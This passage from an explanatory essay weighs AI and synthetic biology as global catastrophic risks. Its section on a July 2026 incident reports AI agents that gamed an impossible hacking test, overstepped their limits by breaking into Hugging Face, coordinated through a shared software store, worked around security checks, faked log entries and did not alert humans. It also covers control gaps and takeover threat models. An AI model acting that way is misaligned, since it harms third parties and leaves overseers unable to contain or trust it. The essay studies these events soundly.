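The last two steps are the same in any nuclear war, so AI matters mainly in the first three. Older computers have already made the mistake in step 2. In November 1979 a training scenario running on live computers showed American commanders what looked like a mass Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles.

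Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the computer. An officer today might have fewer such reasons if one AI system detected the launch, summarised the supporting intelligence and ranked the options. People also tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias). But better analysis might have exposed both false alarms sooner and given commanders more time. It is hard to know which effect would be larger, because real nuclear crises are rare and a military would have to test its system mostly on simulated ones.

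In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers the order to launch but not the analysis behind it. The United States' 2022 nuclear policy had already gone further by requiring a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Neither commitment specifies how much time or independent information that human must have.

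If all five steps happened and the war was large, the result would be a global catastrophe by any of the usual definitions. AI would raise the probability of this by an amount that nobody has measured. The pathway doesn't depend on AI becoming much more capable than it is now.

### Losing control, suddenly or gradually

Arguments about loss of control usually start from two claims that Bostrom popularized. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable system could have almost any aim, including a trivial one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent machine whose sole goal is to make paperclips eliminates people because they might switch it off and because their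 bodies contain material for more paperclips.

The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or hostile. But as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, whether a system seeks resources or continued operation depends on how people built it and what constrains it. A capable AI therefore won't necessarily seek power or resist intervention.

Most accounts of this kind end in a sudden takeover. Ord makes suddenness part of his definition of a catastrophe, which he describes as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis. In the second, AI causes many smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken a society, until a trigger, which might be modest, brings on a collapse from which it cannot recover.

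People already discuss most of the smaller disruptions as ethical or social problems. These include manipulation, disinformation, automated cyberattacks, mass surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs. For example, fabricated evidence could make voters distrust every election result, while repeated attacks make banks and hospitals unreliable. Society could survive each problem alone, but in a financial panic or a long power cut, nobody would trust the officials who normally coordinate the response. Kasirzadeh's broader aim is to show that the two camps in the AI debate are closer than they seem. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called his fears "different" from the ethical concerns of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. If disruptions accumulate as she describes, some of Gebru's concerns could be early stages of what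 Hinton fears.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | An abrupt, large-scale event caused by extremely capable AI | Many smaller disruptions, then a trigger |
| Where warning signs appear | In tests of AI systems and reports of their behaviour | In elections, markets, public services and levels of trust |
| Likely mistake | Waiting for a warning that never comes | Treating each harm as separate and minor |

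Useful evidence about a decisive catastrophe comes early and from a few places, mostly the laboratories that train the most capable systems. Governments may have no second chance to act on it, so they would need their plans ready. In 2025, RAND ran an exercise on such a crisis, the "Robot Insurgency" scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants' priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

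An accumulative catastrophe would leave plenty of evidence, but it would be spread across agencies that each see only their own part. Someone would have to set a threshold for how much damage is too much. Kasirzadeh suggests basing it on risk assessments, historical trends and expert opinion, and updating it regularly, but does not propose one. Without a threshold, almost any bad news could count as confirming the accumulative hypothesis. Her argument depends most on the collapse being permanent, which is also the hardest step to support, since many states have collapsed and people have rebuilt or moved somewhere that still worked. A global collapse might be different, but that needs its own argument. For now, the hypothesis is a better reason to monitor institutions than to expect an existential catastrophe.

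### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with an engineer and a mathematician. The team analysed written scenarios to judge whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation with survivors did not count. In a Scientific American opinion piece, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explained that they set out to disprove their own hypothesis, which was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

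They examined how AI might exploit three familiar dangers:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and fires in the most flammable places would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected, and that AI could help to spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be the communities that isolated themselves.
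- **Climate change.** Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. However, much more potent greenhouse gases exist, and they stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

The team found two extinction scenarios it could not dismiss. It concluded that an AI would fail in either unless it met four conditions. The AI would have to have the objective of causing extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants, and both persuade people to help and hide its own actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without people to maintain it, because causing extinction would take further action after society broke down.

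The study therefore neither predicted extinction nor ruled it out. Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult, but that somebody might plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. His team had been sceptical of forecasts that put a number on the probability of extinction. Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development because people value its benefits. He prefers measures that would reduce the risk whatever its cause, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting potent greenhouse gases and monitoring for new diseases.

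The study does not set an upper limit on the risk, because its three scenarios cannot cover everything a very capable system might do, including combining them. Failing to exclude a scenario also does not show that it is likely. The two critics in Breakthrough Journal ask why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet couldn't simply make more warheads. Part of the answer is that warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas ordinary chemical plants could make the gases. But the gas scenario still assumes that an AI could hide production on an enormous scale, and listing the four capabilities it would need is not evidence that any system is close to having them.

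### Three endpoints and the steps towards them

RAND's question leaves out the outcomes that worry many philosophers most. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The first two are familiar from Ord's definition. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of getting it back, even if they remain alive and prosperous. Avoiding one of these outcomes does not mean avoiding the others, since an AI system that looked after everyone well would make extinction less likely but could still make disempowerment permanent.

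Their main contribution is to treat each path as a series of steps, every one of which needs its own evidence. For a path that runs through a catastrophe, the steps are roughly these:

1. AI sets off a hazardous process.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation.
6. Survivors cannot preserve or restore what they need.
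7. The outcome becomes permanent.

Disempowerment might happen without a disaster. People would hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems, lose the practical ability to influence those decisions, and finally become unable to regain it. Delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, as long as people can still overrule the systems, replace them and change the rules.

Sienicki and Sienicki also express the control problem as a difference, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI is the relevant capability of AI systems, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and stop them. Whether the gap is widening or constant does not establish whether it is dangerous. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is useful for organising questions but cannot be used to calculate a risk. The best available evidence therefore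 comes from cases in which people tried to control AI systems and failed.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious such case became public in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their written reasoning.

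OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to work alone and break into a practice target through one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were unintentionally impossible to beat in that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for information about how the test was scored.

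OpenAI had already tried to stop this. On 6 July, after discovering that agents were abusing the software store, it replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. By 8 July, new agents were communicating through it again.

The agents' written reasoning makes it hard to explain the episode as a misunderstanding. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were also attacking. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents did show some restraint. For example, one dropped its proposal to email a real researcher for access to data after another objected that this would be manipulation.

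The incident therefore shows that OpenAI could not keep the agents isolated and that agents did not reliably follow rules they recognised. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers expect that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. The incident also showed how hard supervision becomes at this scale. The investigators could not have read the records by hand in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

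Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems were not capable of causing a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed five abilities in which AI would first have to improve greatly. The July records contain partial signs of most of these abilities.

| Ability | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Planning alone over long periods | Some agents ran for days and assigned work to hundreds of others, though coordination sometimes broke down |
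| Hiding actions | About 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries, all small tests that the investigators found easy to spot |
| Evading oversight | Agents often worked around automated security checks but rarely reasoned about hiding from people |
| Gaining access to real systems | Agents reached Hugging Face's production servers, but no factories, weapons or power grids |
| Resisting shutdown | When Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents recorded the fact and waited |

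Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). Her view deserves attention because few outsiders have read as many of the records, but nobody knows the total distance to a takeover. The break-in covers the first two of the seven steps above, a hazardous process and real effects. It did not spread on a large scale, partly because many of the agents' runs ended for unknown reasons on 12 July and partly because Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

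The episode provides much less evidence about catastrophe. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the further break-ins at OpenAI after 13 July, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI had also switched off filters that normally block hacking requests, and the investigators thought those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Measured against RAND's list of four capabilities, the agents had no objective of causing extinction, controlled no physical system that could cause it, and depended entirely on computers that people ran.

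### The sceptics' case

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave the best-known objection its name. It compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. To have power over the world, even a capable model needs permissions, money, equipment and people who will act on its output, and organisations provide these slowly, especially where mistakes can kill.

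They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades, because people and organisations change slowly. They also warn that benchmark scores are a poor guide to a system's usefulness in real work. The same caution applies to takeover scenarios, because deceiving governments for months while gaining control of industry would be very unlike a benchmark test.

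The July break-in gives them some support. The agents were skilled at hacking, but they put enormous effort into fooling a check on how they had obtained their answers that OpenAI had never switched on. Hundreds of them could have passed by submitting answers they already had, and many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help. Systems that make such mistakes seem unlikely to manage a secret campaign against humanity, at least for now.

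The same incident also shows where the argument is weakest. Slow adoption limits the harm that AI can do through access that people choose to give it, but the agents in July found working credentials on the internet, and the attack took place within days. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. Slow adoption by institutions would not have helped Hugging Face, though the slowness of the physical world would still limit what an escaped system could do next. The objection also works less well against accumulative risk, because institutions can weaken over years even if adoption is gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy recommendation is resilience, which the participants in RAND's exercise also gave a high priority.

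The critics in Breakthrough Journal have a different objection, that warnings about AI seldom explain how a disaster would happen. In their experience of environmental debates, new dangers usually turn out to resemble old ones once somebody works through the causes. They attribute the July incident to training that rewarded undetected cheating, and to OpenAI giving the agents impossible tasks, a nearly unlimited budget and a poorly secured test environment. The agents copied what human hackers have done for decades, so the critics see no need to suppose that the agents had a will of their own. The critics add that every prominent incident involved models under test, and that nobody has shown dangerous behaviour in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

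They are right to ask for the steps, and right that consciousness is irrelevant. But a failure with a mundane explanation can still do harm. If ordinary training can produce agents that knowingly break rules and cooperate to do it, understanding the cause better helps engineers see what to fix, but it doesn't show that they have fixed it. The incident was also not isolated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's May 2026 report on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. These cases do not refute the claim about commercial products, but companies use their internal agents too, often before anyone outside can examine them.

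The critics also call misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI does and what people want, incoherent because people want different things. Those differences are a problem for anyone trying to build a machine that serves all of humanity. They are much less of a problem in July's case, where the instructions allowed one method and the agents used others, because OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, whatever other people want.

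### The five tests

AI does worse than nuclear war on some of the five tests and better on others, and the answers differ by route.

| Test | AI as a tool | Loss of control | Erosion of institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad can it get? | As bad as the catastrophe it contributes to | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, in theory | Collapse or permanent disempowerment, in theory |
| How well do people understand the mechanism? | Fairly well where the underlying danger is familiar | Early steps observed, later ones only argued | Individual harms observed, their combination barely studied |
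| How many actors could cause it? | Nine states for nuclear command, many more users for other dangers | Mainly the few companies that train the most capable systems | Nobody alone |
| What evidence bears on likelihood? | Past false alarms and misuse | Escapes and rule-breaking, but no catastrophe | Trends in trust and dependence, with no agreed threshold |
| Could people recover? | As from the underlying catastrophe | Only while they can still intervene | Possibly, if they notice in time |

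The small number of companies helps governments guard against loss of control, because they know whom to inspect. This advantage lasts only while few others can train or obtain similar systems. The evidence on likelihood also differs from that for nuclear war, because nuclear weapons have killed people in war and have known effects on cities, while AI has a growing list of control failures that people contained. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, which could mean a negligible risk or a very serious one.

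Recovery from an AI failure depends on whether people have kept the ability to work without AI. A hospital or electricity company that can still run without its AI systems can switch them off when they fail. Once the staff who knew how to do the work have gone, switching off the systems means stopping the service, so managers may leave a faulty system running.

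## Is synthetic biology a global catastrophic or existential risk?

Infectious disease has killed more people than any war, so estimates of the risk from synthetic biology have a historical baseline that estimates for AI lack. The Black Death and the 1918 influenza came nearest to the stricter thresholds for a global catastrophe. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century and HIV has killed more than 40 million since the early 1980s, so both pass the threshold of 10 million deaths, though over decades. The Americas suffered the worst toll of any large region after 1492, when smallpox, measles and other diseases from across the Atlantic, together with war and forced labour, reduced the indigenous population by perhaps 90 per cent in a century and a half.

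Humanity has survived natural diseases for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural pandemics had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent. The true risk per century has therefore probably been lower than 1 in 1,000. The calculation is weaker evidence about today's risk, because most of those centuries had no cities or air travel, though they also had no vaccines. It also doesn't apply to catastrophes that humanity would survive, such as another Black Death.

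### Can a disease be both deadly and contagious?

Smallpox was both lethal and contagious, although some security writers believe evolution prevents this combination in natural diseases. Rickli and Vllasi write that natural pathogens are "either lethal or viral but cannot be both", because a lethal one would kill its host before it could spread. This overstates a real theory, and if it were true, only engineering could produce a disease that was both.

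For much of the twentieth century, many biologists expected diseases to become mild over time, since a dead host is no use to a parasite. In the early 1980s Roy Anderson and Robert May proposed an alternative, now called the trade-off hypothesis. It starts from R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. In a simple model:

R0 = βN / (μ + α + γ)

N is the number of people who can catch the disease, and β measures how easily it spreads. The denominator is the rate at which infections end, because the patient dies of something else (μ), dies of the disease (α) or recovers (γ). If α could change without affecting the other terms, the strain that spreads best would be harmless, because its hosts would stay infectious for longest. But a strain that multiplies faster inside the body often makes its host both sicker and more infectious, so β tends to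 rise along with α. The strain that spreads best then has an intermediate α, which may still be high.

The classic example is the myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years somewhat milder strains had become dominant, but these still killed 70 to 95 per cent.

Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of unvaccinated people who caught its main form, and each patient typically infected several others. It could do both because most victims died in the second week of illness or later, after they had time to infect their families. It circulated for many centuries without becoming harmless and disappeared only because of vaccination. Untreated HIV is an even more extreme case, since it kills nearly everyone infected, but only after about ten years. In the 2009 review that Rickli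 and Vllasi cite for their claim, Samuel Alizon and colleagues in fact concluded that trade-offs exist but are more complicated than the simple model, which makes sweeping predictions difficult.

The theory also predicts little about diseases that have only just reached people from animals, since they have had no time to adapt to us. About half of the people with confirmed H5 bird flu have died, though the true fatality rate is probably lower because doctors miss mild cases. So far the virus has not spread efficiently from person to person.

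### What deliberate design would change

Natural selection favors pathogens that spread, and any deaths they cause are a side effect. Someone designing a pathogen could aim for harm directly and would not need it to persist. They might also find combinations of traits that evolution has never reached. Past pandemics therefore set no firm upper limit on how severe an engineered one could be.

That doesn't mean anyone could build something worse than smallpox. Biologists cannot reliably predict from a genome how contagious or deadly a virus will be, and a change that improves one trait often damages another. A released pathogen would also keep evolving, and the trade-off would start to apply to it.

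Killing everyone would be far harder than causing a catastrophe, because a contagious disease spreads less as fewer people are left to infect. In the simplest epidemic model, the share of people who never catch it, s, satisfies s = e^(−R0(1−s)), where R0 is the average number of people each case infects when no one is immune. About 6 per cent of people are never infected if R0 is 3, and about 0.7 per cent if R0 is 5, which is still more than 50 million people worldwide.

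The real number would probably be much higher, because the model assumes that people mix at random and take no precautions. In 1918 American Samoa closed its harbours and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost more than a fifth of its population. The RAND team that studied extinction in 2025 also considered isolated communities the main obstacle to it. Some of the infected would survive too, unless the disease were deadlier than any known pandemic. An engineered pandemic could still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's wider sense if the survivors never rebuilt.

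This argument assumes that the disease needs people to carry it. Bacteria that could live in soil and water, and that no animal or plant could fight off, would not run out of hosts in the same way.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, although chemists have worked with individual mirror molecules for decades and hope to use them in drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

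In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against ever making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, was published alongside a 299-page technical report. It argues that immune systems might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or break it down, because they recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check also depend on matching shapes. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but some have no handedness and would still be usable. A sufficiently hardy strain might therefore spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. According to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and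 Moorhouse, the scientists who wrote the technical report believe that such a strain could drive vulnerable species to extinction.

If this is right, mirror bacteria are more plausibly an existential risk than any contagious virus. People could not wait out the outbreak in isolation, because the bacteria would still be in the ground when they came out, and no one could remove them.

The warning is more credible because its signatories include researchers who had hoped to build such organisms themselves. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that many of the scientists at a 2019 meeting of the US National Science Foundation had changed their minds by 2024. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the work does not depend on breakthroughs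 that might never happen, and that she could list the remaining steps.

Every part of the case is still an inference, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. The main doubt is whether one could infect anything. To cause an infection, a bacterium often has to attach to the host's cells or use their molecules, which also depends on shape. The British government's scientific advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but hinder some ways of infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a regional news report. The shortage of food might also keep mirror bacteria rare.

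Estimates of when somebody could create mirror life also vary. Two of the *Science* authors, writing in Think Global Health, estimate 10 to 30 years, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove difficult.

The experiment that would settle this uncertainty is the one the scientists want to prevent. Bostrom's definition would count mirror life as an existential risk until somebody ruled it out, which may be impossible to do safely. But the case for restraint doesn't depend on a high probability of disaster, because the world would lose little by never making a whole mirror organism. Most of the medical benefits would come from separate mirror molecules, which the scientists want to keep allowing. They concluded that mirror bacteria should not be created unless convincing evidence emerges that they would be safe.

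Since then, scientists have held conferences on the subject in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. Some of them founded a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to support the discussion. KZ24 reports that in 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, and that in July of that year RAND published a strategy for ensuring that nobody creates mirror life. KZ24 also names *The Economist* among those urging governments to agree not to fund the work and to control orders for unusual biochemical components. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* similarly argues for global rules.

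None of these recommendations is binding on laboratories. The science writer Tom Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than the wide agreement against it might suggest. Useful research on mirror molecules overlaps with research that would bring a mirror cell closer, so regulators would have to decide where acceptable work ends. They at least have time to do so, whereas most governments learned about nuclear weapons only after the first had been used.

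### Does AI help novices do laboratory work?

No one can make mirror bacteria yet, but some people can already make known pathogens, and the immediate worry is that AI will increase the number of people who can. Researchers measure this as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it. By early 2025, AI models were scoring extremely well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

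Novices can get much of this knowledge from AI models when the task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience sets of difficult questions and computer problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Almost 90 per cent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

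The best test of physical work had a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave half of them only the internet, and the other half the internet and the leading models of summer 2025 without the usual safety filters. Everyone had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled virus work with harmless materials. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

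Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others) and got further through the steps of most tasks. But the models often gave wrong answers when a task needed exact information, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

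So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely, no benefit is possible, and a fivefold improvement is very unlikely.

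That applies to models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of real work, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. Neither study tested people who already had some training, who are fewer but need much less help and are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

### What forecasters expected

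Before anyone knew the results of the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median predictions:

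| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, perhaps because they know the work so well that they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They put the chance at 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that 25 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

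An earlier survey found that experts expected AI to matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most thought AI would not match such a team until after 2030, but the institute then found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

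Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast implied that the risk rose fivefold that spring. Yet when the institute questioned the 77 forecasters later in the year, their median forecast was still 0.3 per cent. The two panels were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people attach less importance to a test score once a model has achieved it. They may be right to do so, given the laboratory results.

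GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model based on past cases and expert opinion. In the model, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1 per cent if AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also gives real help with planning. The 2025 trial did not find an increase anywhere near that large in the share of people able to do such work.

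None of these figures is an estimate of global catastrophe. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would have to kill a hundred times as many to reach even the lowest common threshold for one. Estimates for disasters on that scale, such as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 models, depend on much thinner evidence.

### AI for designing biology, and who is using it

Chatbots are not the only concern. Specialised models trained on biological data can design proteins and predict their shapes. In the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee judged what such tools added to three kinds of misuse, as of early 2025:

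| Misuse | What AI tools could do | Likely scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins | Already possible | Local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Model a few relevant features, with poor data | Uncertain |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | Not possible | Potentially a pandemic |

The most feasible misuse, which involved toxins, was the least able to cause a global catastrophe because toxins do not spread from person to person. The committee also stressed that a design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, and that AI does little to make production and testing easier.

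The last row of the table went out of date quickly. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked. The researchers had used a well-studied virus as a guide, and the new viruses cannot infect people. Designing a virus that could cause a human pandemic would also require predicting how it behaves in human bodies and populations, for which there is much less data. The committee recommended watching for such data to appear. If someone assembles a dataset linking viral genes to how a disease spreads, for example, the committee said governments should start testing whether AI models trained on it can design more dangerous viruses.

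Evidence about who actually asks AI for this kind of help is rare, because only the companies can see it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases involving its model Claude. News coverage such as Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* gave the impression that the company had stopped all of them. It eventually banned accounts in the cases it found, but its automatic filters had stopped only part of the work:

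- The filters refused requests for help with a grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus, in research planned at a military institute. The platform through which the researchers used Claude later sent such requests to other companies' models.
- A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters kept this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks they gave mostly clerical help.
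- One customer of a reseller had a much stronger model draft a whole grant application, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded, since Anthropic designed its filters to keep novices away from known agents that could cause a catastrophe.

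Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and much of the same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers. The company also sells access to its models, so its conclusion that powerful biology tools should go only to verified users isn't neutral, though it may well be right. The cases are weak evidence of uplift, because nobody measured what the researchers could have done without the models. They are better evidence about which users to worry about, since all five involved working scientists, several with state support, whereas most of the published trials concern novices.

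### Laboratory skill and the record of past programmes

Sceptics argue that knowledge was never the main barrier. Laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and by watching others and can't easily write down. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even rich states struggled to develop bioweapons because such skill is hard to transfer and secrecy makes cooperation harder. The results of the 2025 trial, which gave novices a free laboratory and the best AI then available, seem to support her argument.

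The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world, and it had a great deal of money and trained scientists. It tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the early 1990s but is not known to have killed anyone with them. Its worst attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical weapon and killed 13 people. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them.

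States have got much further. Japan's army killed thousands of people in China with biological weapons and experiments before and during the Second World War. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and produced smallpox and plague for military use. Many scientists at Biopreparat, its civilian arm, believed that they were doing basic or defensive research, an example Anthropic uses to explain why a researcher's own account of a project may be unreliable. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the real cause became public only in the 1990s. Several states probably still have offensive programmes, according to the US intelligence assessment for 2026, which Anthropic cites in an account of its biology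 safeguards.

The record therefore supports the sceptics on amateurs and small groups, but it is less reassuring about governments. Governments have been the most able to cause a pandemic but have had the least reason to, because a contagious weapon would also infect their own people. Aum had a reason to cause one but lacked the ability. Better tools could give that ability to groups like Aum, or to a single trained person acting alone.

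An epidemic can also start by accident, without anyone intending harm. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to one from the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world, killing perhaps 700,000 people. Viruses normally change a great deal in 20 years, so most specialists think that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If so, people have already caused one epidemic of the size that the forecasters were asked about. One such event since 1945 would be a rate of a little over 1 per cent a year, several times the forecasters' 0.3 per cent. A single event is weak evidence about the rate, and vaccine makers are more careful today, but the forecasters' baseline is still oddly low for a survey that covered accidents as well as attacks.

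### Screening DNA orders

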